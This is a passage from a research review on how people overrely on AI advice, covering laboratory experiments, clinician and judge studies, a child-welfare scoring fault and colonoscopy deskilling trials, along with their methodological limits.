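Reweighting can't estimate results for combinations that no participant saw. If hard puzzles had never come with AI-after advice, the formula would add zero for the hard half of the trials and return 42.5%, as though everyone had got every hard puzzle wrong. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proves that this kind of bias arises whenever some actions have no chance of being chosen. Records from real products are especially likely to have such gaps. If software shows advice only when the AI is at least 90% confident, researchers can't learn from its logs how people would treat less confident advice.

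In four of the five public datasets, every participant answered before seeing the advice, so no reweighting can show how they would have answered if the advice had come with the question.

The method in its simple form also assumes that people's responses to a question don't depend on what they saw before it. The scarcity effect in the alien experiment without timers contradicts this, so reweighting trials from that experiment's mixed condition would overestimate overreliance under a policy that always showed AI-before advice.

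The betting data show how long the effects of earlier trials can last. Participants who saw five confidently wrong answers bet about 5 cents on average afterward, compared with 7 cents in the group that never saw them. The first group's bets stayed lower for the rest of the session.

Researchers could instead reweight whole sequences of trials, but the amount of usable data falls quickly as the sequences get longer. With three kinds of help chosen separately for each question, the chance that someone received a particular sequence over ten questions is 1 in 59,049. Buçinca and colleagues' design partly avoids this problem because each concept kept one kind of help throughout a block. Roughly a quarter of the blocks would therefore match a policy of always giving explanations. If they had chosen the kind of help again for each of the four questions, only about one in 256 would match. However,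 the help people received on other concepts could have influenced them.

Finally, the estimate applies only to the kind of people who took part and the AI they used. If the new setting has more hard questions, researchers can give the hard trials more weight, but they can't use reweighting to estimate how doctors would behave if every participant was a student, or how people would respond to subtle errors if the AI made only obvious ones.

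### Can older data predict reliance on current chatbots?

No one seems to have published a test of whether a model fitted to one of these datasets can predict who will follow a current chatbot's mistakes. The existing tests are easier. Dhuliawala and colleagues' best model correctly predicted 85% of the time whether new participants would accept the AI's answer, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common response, but those participants played the same game with the same simulated AI as the people whose data the model was fitted to.

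Vodrahalli and colleagues came closer when they repeated their experiment with 37 dermatologists and a real image-recognition model. They refitted their statistical model to the new data instead of using the old one to make predictions, but the two versions can be compared. People were less likely to change an answer they felt sure of, and this effect was about as strong for dermatologists (a coefficient of −0.53) as for the general public (−0.58). Members of the public were also more likely to use advice from whichever source they thought was better at the task, AI or people (0.24). The coefficient for dermatologists was −0.28, but it was too uncertain to show a real reversal.

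Dermatologists used the AI's advice less often than the public did. They changed their answers after 30% of its recommendations, compared with 34% to 55% in the four tasks for the public. A model fitted to the public's data might therefore predict which answers dermatologists would change but overestimate how many.

Zhang's data are the closest match for chatbots, but they are probably out of date because they were collected a few months after ChatGPT's release. Students who had more experience with chatbots gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from one, by about 5 percentage points for each step on a scale of past use (95% confidence interval 0 to 10). Students also gave this advice more weight after seeing it do well. A model fitted to these data could therefore underestimate how much people now rely on chatbots that they use regularly and that make fewer mistakes. The students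 also received a single answer to each question and couldn't reply, whereas chatbot users can ask for clarification or challenge the reasoning.

The interface that He and colleagues released would make a direct test fairly cheap. Researchers could replace the old model's loan advice with a current chatbot's recorded answers, publish predictions based on the earlier participants, and then recruit new ones. They would also need to show the original advice to a randomly chosen half of the new participants, to tell whether any failed predictions were due to the new advice or the new participants.

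## Do expertise, stakes and realistic tasks change the results?

Little of the available data comes from professionals. Nearly all of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used simulated AI. The studies averaged about 309 participants, so sample size was not the main weakness. About 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about half acknowledged such limits.

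A laboratory experiment usually differs from real work in several ways at once. If students follow more wrong advice than doctors do, the reason could be their lack of knowledge, the low stakes or the artificial task. To find out which of these matter, researchers have to vary them or run experiments under more realistic conditions.

### Why researchers use artificial tasks

Artificial tasks, such as choosing medicines for aliens, have advantages. Participants all start with the same knowledge because none of them has done the task before. The rules on the screen determine which medicine is best, whereas two doctors may disagree about a real diagnosis or learn the answer only years later. Experimenters can also make two sets of puzzles equally hard, which is difficult to do with real patients' cases.

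A realistic subject doesn't guarantee a realistic decision either. Lai and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a task because a dataset is available, which helps explain why, in so many experiments, people predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Judges make related decisions, but an online worker who reads a short profile lacks a judge's training and information.

Lai and colleagues also distinguish tasks by where the correct answer comes from. It can come from human judgment, such as whether a photograph contains a train, or from facts outside that judgment, such as whether a defendant reoffends or a hotel review is deceptive. People do little better than guess on some tasks of the second kind, so they have almost no way to catch the AI's errors. Their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a radiologist who can see a tumour on the scan would use AI advice.

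Whether people can check the advice may therefore matter more than whether the task resembles real work. By that standard, the alien puzzle is closer to many professional decisions than the hotel review task is.

### Guessing what the AI will say

Some experiments ask participants to predict what the AI will say rather than make a decision, on the assumption that someone who understands an AI will also use its advice well. Researchers call this a proxy task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption by using the same 24 photographs of meals for a proxy task and a decision task.

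In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw each meal's true fat content and predicted whether the AI would judge it to be above a certain level. In the decision task, 102 other workers judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw a simulated AI's recommendation with an explanation. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. The explanation was a set of photographs of four similar meals for half of the meals, and a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised for the other half.

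| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well and that people liked the similar meals better. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists, even though they followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often with them. On a question with two possible answers, participants followed 52% of the wrong recommendations with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals (p = 0.01).

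Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can make a decision by skipping it and accepting the recommendation. They also had 11 people do the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Eleven people are too few to be sure, but asking people to talk about advice may change how they use it.

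The proxy and decision tasks were separate experiments with different pay ($2 and $5), so the task may not be the only cause of the reversal. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But even their "actual" decision was a paid online worker's judgment about a photograph. The study is good evidence that findings from one laboratory task can fail to carry over to another, but it does not show that the decision task predicts what people do at work.

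### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

Participants usually lose little by being wrong, so researchers often attach money to correct answers. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI. Researchers offered bonuses in 52 of them. In 36, they gave a purpose for the pay, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. Eight didn't mention incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

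Few experiments have varied the payment, and their results differ. Kaur and colleagues cite one that found that rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on trust. These results may not conflict, since trust and reliance are different.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) first reported that pressure improves people's use of AI advice. In their first experiment, 85 online workers (after exclusions) judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that misjudged half of them. Forty workers expected a fixed payment. For each mistake, the other 45 could lose $0.80 of a possible $2 bonus in the high-stakes half of the task, and $0.10 of a possible $1 bonus in the low-stakes half.

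In the high-stakes half, participants switched to correct advice more often than people with fixed pay (a higher RAIR, p = 0.008). They were no better at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong (RSR, p = 0.995), and in the low-stakes half they were worse at it (p = 0.013). So the evidence of improvement over fixed pay was for underreliance, not overreliance. Overall accuracy was 49% with money at risk and 48% without.

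The improvement was also tiny. Haduong and Smith report an effect size of 0.023, which means a randomly chosen high-stakes result would be better than a randomly chosen fixed-pay result only about 2 percentage points more often than it would be worse. With 85 people, a difference this small could be statistically significant only if the test treated each decision as a separate observation. Treating decisions this way overstates the certainty, because each person made many of them.

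In their 2025 revision, which covers the experiment with 302 people, Haduong and Smith no longer claimed a general benefit. The threat of losing money made participants spend 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer on the advice, but accuracy hardly changed. The effect on reliance depended on the explanation:

| Explanation | Effect of money at risk on RAIR | Effect of money at risk on RSR |
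|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell |
| Highlighted words | Rose | Little change |
| Written by ChatGPT | Fell | Fell |

Extra care may have achieved so little because of the task. Participants in the first version were right about half the time, no better than guessing, so trying harder couldn't help them identify the fake reviews. Haduong and Smith suggest testing pressure on tasks that people can do better than chance. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments used puzzles of this kind, and participants who received bonuses and feedback followed fewer wrong answers. Stakes may therefore reduce overreliance only when effort helps people find the right answer, although the feedback could also explain Shaw and Nave's result.

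Even the high stakes in these experiments came to less than a dollar per decision. At work, a mistake can injure someone, and the person who made it may have to answer for it. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility was associated with less appropriate reliance on AI, though the managers only reported what they would do. Responsibility might lead one person to check the advice more carefully and another to follow it because a decision that matches the AI's is easier to defend.

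### Clinicians given wrong advice

Paying online workers a bonus doesn't give them a professional's knowledge. To test whether that knowledge protects against overreliance, several experiments have given clinicians wrong advice on cases from their own field.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into the standard categories for how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed the suggestions they were shown came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

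In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On half the scans, the AI marked something that was not an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice → wrong advice | Scans with a false alarm rated as clear, without AI → with AI |
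|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

In both studies, wrong advice affected the least experienced readers most, but even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

The mammogram figures don't show how much the AI's wrong suggestions reduced accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study had no comparison with reading without AI. The drop from 82% to 46% therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of whatever help the correct ones gave. A reader's wrong rating may also differ from the AI's, because the scale has several categories.

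The aneurysm study includes unaided readings, so the fall from 63% to 23% is a better estimate of the harm. But it had only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually careful reader could make a whole group look resistant. Experienced readers may also differ from beginners in other ways, such as their attitude to computers.

Like lay people in the experiments with planted misses, radiologists seem vulnerable when an AI overlooks something. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. Readers also spent less time looking at the images of those cancers, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly rather than weighing the evidence and siding with the AI.

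#### Hospital cases and chatbot advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in the United States on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians identified the causes correctly 73% of the time. Ordinary AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased AI, which, for example, treated being 80 or older as a sign of pneumonia, lowered it by 11.3 points. When the clinicians could also see which parts of the X-ray the biased AI had supposedly used, the loss was 9.1 points, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

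*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Physicians trained in AI could choose whether to consult advice from a chatbot, identified as ChatGPT-4o in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. Only one of the two groups had advice that contained errors. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The group with flawed advice was also 18.3 points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first.

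The newsletter attributes the 14 points to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. If physicians working alone would have scored 80%, for example, then good advice raised accuracy by about 5 points and flawed advice lowered it by about 9. Measuring each effect separately would require a group without AI. Because consulting the chatbot was voluntary, the average includes any physicians who never read the bad advice, so the effect on those who did could be larger.

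These experiments carried no risk to patients. Clinicians might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift when nobody is studying them. Experimenters have also mostly studied tasks that are easy to move into a laboratory. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the controlled evidence comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology, and that no comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong suggestions while they scanned a patient.

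The clinical studies don't show whether professionals overrely less than lay people, because lay people can't do clinical tasks such as reading a mammogram. Vodrahalli and colleagues came close to a direct comparison. They found that dermatologists changed their answers less often than the general public, but the two groups did different tasks.

### Quiz teams in live contests

Quiz players know their subject and want to win, and experimenters can give them wrong answers without endangering anyone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia contest. The players formed nine teams, which chose their AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. These systems answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. They ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current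 ones.

In one part of the game, a team first agreed on an answer without AI. It then saw two AI teammates' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer for points. The first answer was right 43% of the time and the final answer 82%. Picking the better AI on every question would have given 78%, so the teams achieved complementarity. Teams that started with a correct answer abandoned it for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

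The quiz rate is far below the 41% to 59% for AI-before advice in the alien experiments, but Gor and colleagues calculated it differently.

The alien rate counts only trials with bad recommendations. The quiz rate counts all 666 correct first answers, and in 604 of those cases at least one AI teammate agreed with the team:

| AI teammates' answers | Correct first answers | Abandoned for a wrong AI answer |
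|---|---|---|
| At least one agreed with the team | 604 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Neither agreed with the team | 62 | 8 (12.9%) |
| Total | 666 | 11 (1.7%) |

When the teams had no support from either AI, they abandoned about one in eight of their correct answers. With only 62 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%.

The quiz rate also leaves out teams that didn't start with a correct answer. In about half of all cases, teams had no first answer or weren't confident in it. They adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73% of those cases. Under the quiz's rule, a team that didn't know the answer and copied a wrong one isn't counted as overreliant, although a person who did the same in the alien medicine task would be.

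Different rules for measuring overreliance can give very different rates for the same behaviour. The invented participants in the earlier 80-trial example followed 50% of the wrong recommendations, but their overreliance would be 19% under the quiz's rule, because they gave up nine of their 48 correct first answers.

Even the 12.9% is hard to compare with other experiments. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people gave up about 30% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but they were often guessing, whereas a quiz player who remembers a fact has a better reason to keep their answer. The quiz teams could also discuss the advice and compare two AIs, while most laboratory participants work alone with one. Gor and colleagues' counts are also inconsistent, since their rates are based on 666 correct first answers and 998 wrong ones, a total of 1,664, but they recorded only 1,440 decisions.

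Knowledge that protects people from bad advice could also lead them to reject good advice. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 cases. One strong team tended to reject correct advice, while a weak one tended to accept wrong advice. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

When the AIs disagreed, teams became better at picking the correct one over the course of the tournaments, going from 27% of cases to 75%. The questions changed from round to round, so some of the improvement may reflect easier choices. But regular users of an AI have months to learn when it fails, and a 20-minute experiment may miss most of that learning.

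The contest gave the players a reason to care, although the top prize at each tournament was only $150. Gor and colleagues did not compare the players with novices, or with experts playing without a contest. The players' knowledge or motivation, the discussion, or the second AI could have kept the rate low.

### Which differences matter

The evidence is strongest for the effects of task form and professional experience. Buçinca and colleagues replicated their finding that people's preferences reverse when they make decisions themselves instead of predicting the AI's. In two radiology studies, experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than beginners, but both studies were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

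Stakes can change how long people spend on a decision, but small payments haven't consistently reduced overreliance. Nobody has shown what happens when a patient's health or a professional's job is at stake, and experimenters can't ethically plant harmful errors to find out. Simulated AI may also affect the results, mainly because scripted errors may follow a different pattern from real ones. This effect is only suspected, since none of these studies compared real and simulated systems that gave the same advice.

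There is little evidence on whether the same conditions raise or lower overreliance in both professionals and lay people. Time pressure is one of the few conditions researchers have tested in both groups, and the results for pathologists were too uncertain to confirm those for lay people solving the alien puzzles. Wrong advice lowers accuracy among online workers, physicians and radiologists, so the basic effect isn't limited to untrained people with nothing at stake. But an overreliance rate measured in one of these groups is not a reliable estimate for another.

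## What do field and retrospective data show, and what do they hide?

Professionals at work have the training, information and stakes that laboratory participants often lack, so records of their decisions could show how serious overreliance is in practice. But these records usually lack something a researcher needs to calculate overreliance, such as the professional's answer before seeing the AI's advice or a verified correct answer.

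### Why ordinary records rarely reveal overreliance

At work, a decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, court records will later show whether that person committed a new crime. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether they would have committed one if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. The judge's decisions select which outcomes, or "labels", can be observed.

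Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for 100 defendants. The judge follows the recommendation for 60 of them and releases the other 40, eight of whom commit a new crime. The recommendation was wrong for the other 32 people released. To calculate how often the judge followed a wrong recommendation, a researcher also needs to know how many of the 60 people jailed would have committed no new crime if released.

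| People in jail who would have committed no crime | Total wrong recommendations | Share of wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 32 | 0% |
| 30 of 60 | 62 | 48% |
| 48 of 60 (the same share as among those released) | 80 | 60% |
| 60 of 60 | 92 | 65% |

The records are consistent with every row. The figure would be 60% if the people in jail resembled those released, but the judge probably released the ones who seemed safest. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the number of missing outcomes would grow with them. Similarly, in medicine, if a radiologist and an AI both call a scan clear, the patient is unlikely to have a biopsy, and doctors may find a missed tumour only years later.

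Even when every outcome is recorded, records rarely show what the person would have decided without the AI, so researchers can't tell a doctor who copies the AI from one who would have agreed anyway.

Professionals can often choose when to consult an AI, which also makes comparing their accuracy with and without it misleading. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and using the AI raises accuracy on hard cases to 60%. If the doctor uses the AI only for hard cases, the doctor's recorded accuracy will be 60% with the AI and 90% without it, even though the AI helped.

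Finally, a person who rejects advice may have information the AI lacks. An algorithm that uses only a family's official records can't account for a caller's report that a child is in immediate danger. Someone who ignores a low risk score after such a call isn't underrelying on the algorithm.

### A software fault in child welfare

Software faults occasionally produce the wrong advice that an experimenter would otherwise have to plant. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied such a fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers could hardly have planted errors in live cases.

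When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers a tool that condensed hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20, reflecting the chance that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

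After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the tool was calculating some scores from incorrect data. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score that each report should have received. If workers had blindly followed the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have led to investigations equally often, whatever their recalculated score. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those on which workers had no discretion.

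| Reports received after the tool's launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, but the recalculated score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |
| All reports displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers seem to have recognised many reports whose risk the tool had understated. Among reports whose recalculated score was high enough for the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

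Workers were less consistent when the tool overstated the risk. They were clearly less likely to screen in reports with inflated scores only when the displayed score was in the highest range. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers often overrode false mandatory labels even though this required a supervisor's approval. But workers still screened in 57% of the reports with those labels. That figure doesn't measure the tool's influence, because some of these reports probably deserved an investigation for other reasons, and some may have had a recalculated score just below the threshold.

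The tool changed which reports workers investigated. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share screened in for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports screened in stayed at about 45%.

#### What the fault can't show

The recalculated score shows what the tool would have displayed if it had worked, but a working tool can still misjudge a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the social workers who visited the families opened a case. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, they opened one for more than half of those whose score understated the risk and for 15% of the rest. This suggests that the workers who screened the reports chose well, but the outcome exists only for reports they screened in, so the selective labels problem remains.

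The researchers also couldn't see how workers had handled comparable reports without the tool, because they couldn't reproduce the fault for reports from before the launch. A worker who decided mainly from the phone call would appear to correct a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. The results therefore show that workers didn't follow the display blindly, but not how often they detected an error.

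Part of the pattern could come from recalculating the scores. Information about a family changes over time, including who the suspected perpetrator is. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the tool would appear to have understated the risk in investigated reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

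The fault may also have been unusually easy to overcome, because workers could still see the correct data in the county's own system and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might have done worse. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. The child-welfare workers instead coped better with scores that were too low, so professionals don't always resist the same kind of error.

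### Randomly giving judges an algorithm's advice

Researchers can solve part of the baseline problem by randomly choosing which real cases come with advice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, assigning cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, they describe their study as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

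Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring formula, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. When a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. They calculated the scores for the other cases too but didn't show them to the judge.

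The table uses preliminary data on 1,891 cases from the first year, with the breakdown by recommendation that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Received a signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
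| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the advice had little overall effect on decisions, and the judge did impose cash bail about equally often with and without the advice. But the advice seems to have changed which defendants received cash bail, because agreement with the algorithm rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), to 75.5%. Ordinary court records would contain only the 75.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for heavy reliance. The trial shows that the judge would have agreed with the algorithm about 70% of the time without the advice.

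#### Did the extra agreement do harm?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to test whether advice changes the number of mistakes despite selective labels. They count two kinds of mistake. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The records never show the second kind directly, but random assignment lets them compare its frequency between the groups.

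Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would return to court on a signature bond. In the group without advice, 487 people (51.6%) received a signature bond and returned, compared with 484 (51.1%) in the group with advice. Slightly more such people in the advice group must therefore have faced unnecessary cash bail. The share who received a signature bond and missed court was also almost the same (23.1% without advice and 23.3% with it). Together, the two changes raise mistakes about missed court dates by less than one percentage point.

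Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the judge's error rate. But a simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +8 percentage points, so the advice could still have moderately helped or harmed decisions.

The trial therefore measures the effect of giving advice, not overreliance. An unchanged error rate could mean that the advice altered few decisions, or that harmful changes cancelled out helpful ones. The trial can't identify the cases where the judge would have been right alone but followed a wrong recommendation, because no case was decided both with and without advice.

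More agreement wasn't necessarily desirable either. The algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for many people who didn't need it. The judge also had information that the algorithm lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes details of the defendant's job and family. The judge was probably sensible to reject the advice in many cases.

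The trial may also understate the advice's influence. A judge who sees recommendations in half of all cases may learn which kinds of cases the algorithm rates as risky and apply that knowledge to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

The same professionals can decide the same cases differently in an experiment than in real work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others none of them had seen. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory recommendations with the original clinical ones on whether to recall each woman for more tests.

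On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their performance differed less from one radiologist to another in the clinic (p < 0.01). If the same happens in experiments on AI advice, professionals may look less skilled, and their skill more varied, than at work.

But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in the earlier study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic and not in the laboratory. They may have done better in the clinic partly because the software helped them.

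Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in the clinic and the laboratory. Ten experts each reread 200 mammograms that they had first read between 2007 and 2011. Agreement between their original and new readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. It fell to 0.69 in the laboratory when they lacked the patients' earlier images. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement was only 0.77. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from ordinary variation between readings rather than from the laboratory.

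Unlike the radiologists in the 2008 study, these readers tended to do better in the tests than in their original work. The design probably accounts for part of that improvement. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had originally caught and ten they had missed, which set the original detection rate at about 50%. Readers who normally catch more than half of cancers would tend to improve on a second reading even if the setting made no difference.

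The laboratory may also change how cautious people are. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers in a laboratory recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases with no limit on recalls, compared with a clinical standard of about 10% for a first screening. They knew no patient would undergo unnecessary tests, and they may have expected more cancers than usual. They also lacked medical histories and earlier images, which could have made them recall women to be safe.

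None of these studies measured overreliance, but such a shift could affect it. A radiologist who is more willing to recall patients in a laboratory may also be more willing to accept an AI's false alarm and less willing to accept its judgment that a scan is clear. Laboratory experiments could therefore overstate overreliance on false alarms and understate overreliance on missed findings.

### Colonoscopy without AI after AI arrived

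Field data can also show how people work without an AI they have become used to. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. They then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

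The researchers compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in roughly the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced the AI. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
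| After AI arrived, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. A literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

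The evidence for that explanation is weak, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have given doctors less time or made them more tired.

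The workload explanation is hard to test with these data, because they don't include how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them.

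Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall. The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. A worse period would tend to follow an unusually good three months even if nothing had changed.

The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors' adenoma detection rate with AI was 3 percentage points lower than their rate before AI arrived. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points on average, so if doctors had merely come to depend on it, their rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. The drop could be due to chance, but it also fits a change that affected all colonoscopies, such as different patients or heavier workloads. Doctors might also have searched less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

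A lower detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The study didn't record whether anyone followed wrong AI advice, so it measured a possible consequence of overreliance rather than overreliance itself. It also lacks a ground truth for each patient, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed.

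If doctors do become less careful without AI, randomised trials could exaggerate its benefits. Detection was 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI seemed to help even though both rates were below the original. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits in the same way. Zhou replies that this depends on each trial's design, including whether the doctors who worked without AI had also used it at other times.

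#### A Norwegian trial with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors from November 2021 to June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
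|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group performed significantly differently after they stopped using it than before they started. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start (95% confidence interval). This is consistent with a modest loss, but is evidence against a lasting one as large as the 31% drop in Poland. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian doctors counted polyps by size, without laboratory confirmation that they were adenomas.

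Both results could be correct, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. However, every doctor went through the three phases in the same order over a long period, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a decline, especially among less experienced doctors. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not fall. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes that study as a reassuring signal.

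### Incident reports and chatbot logs

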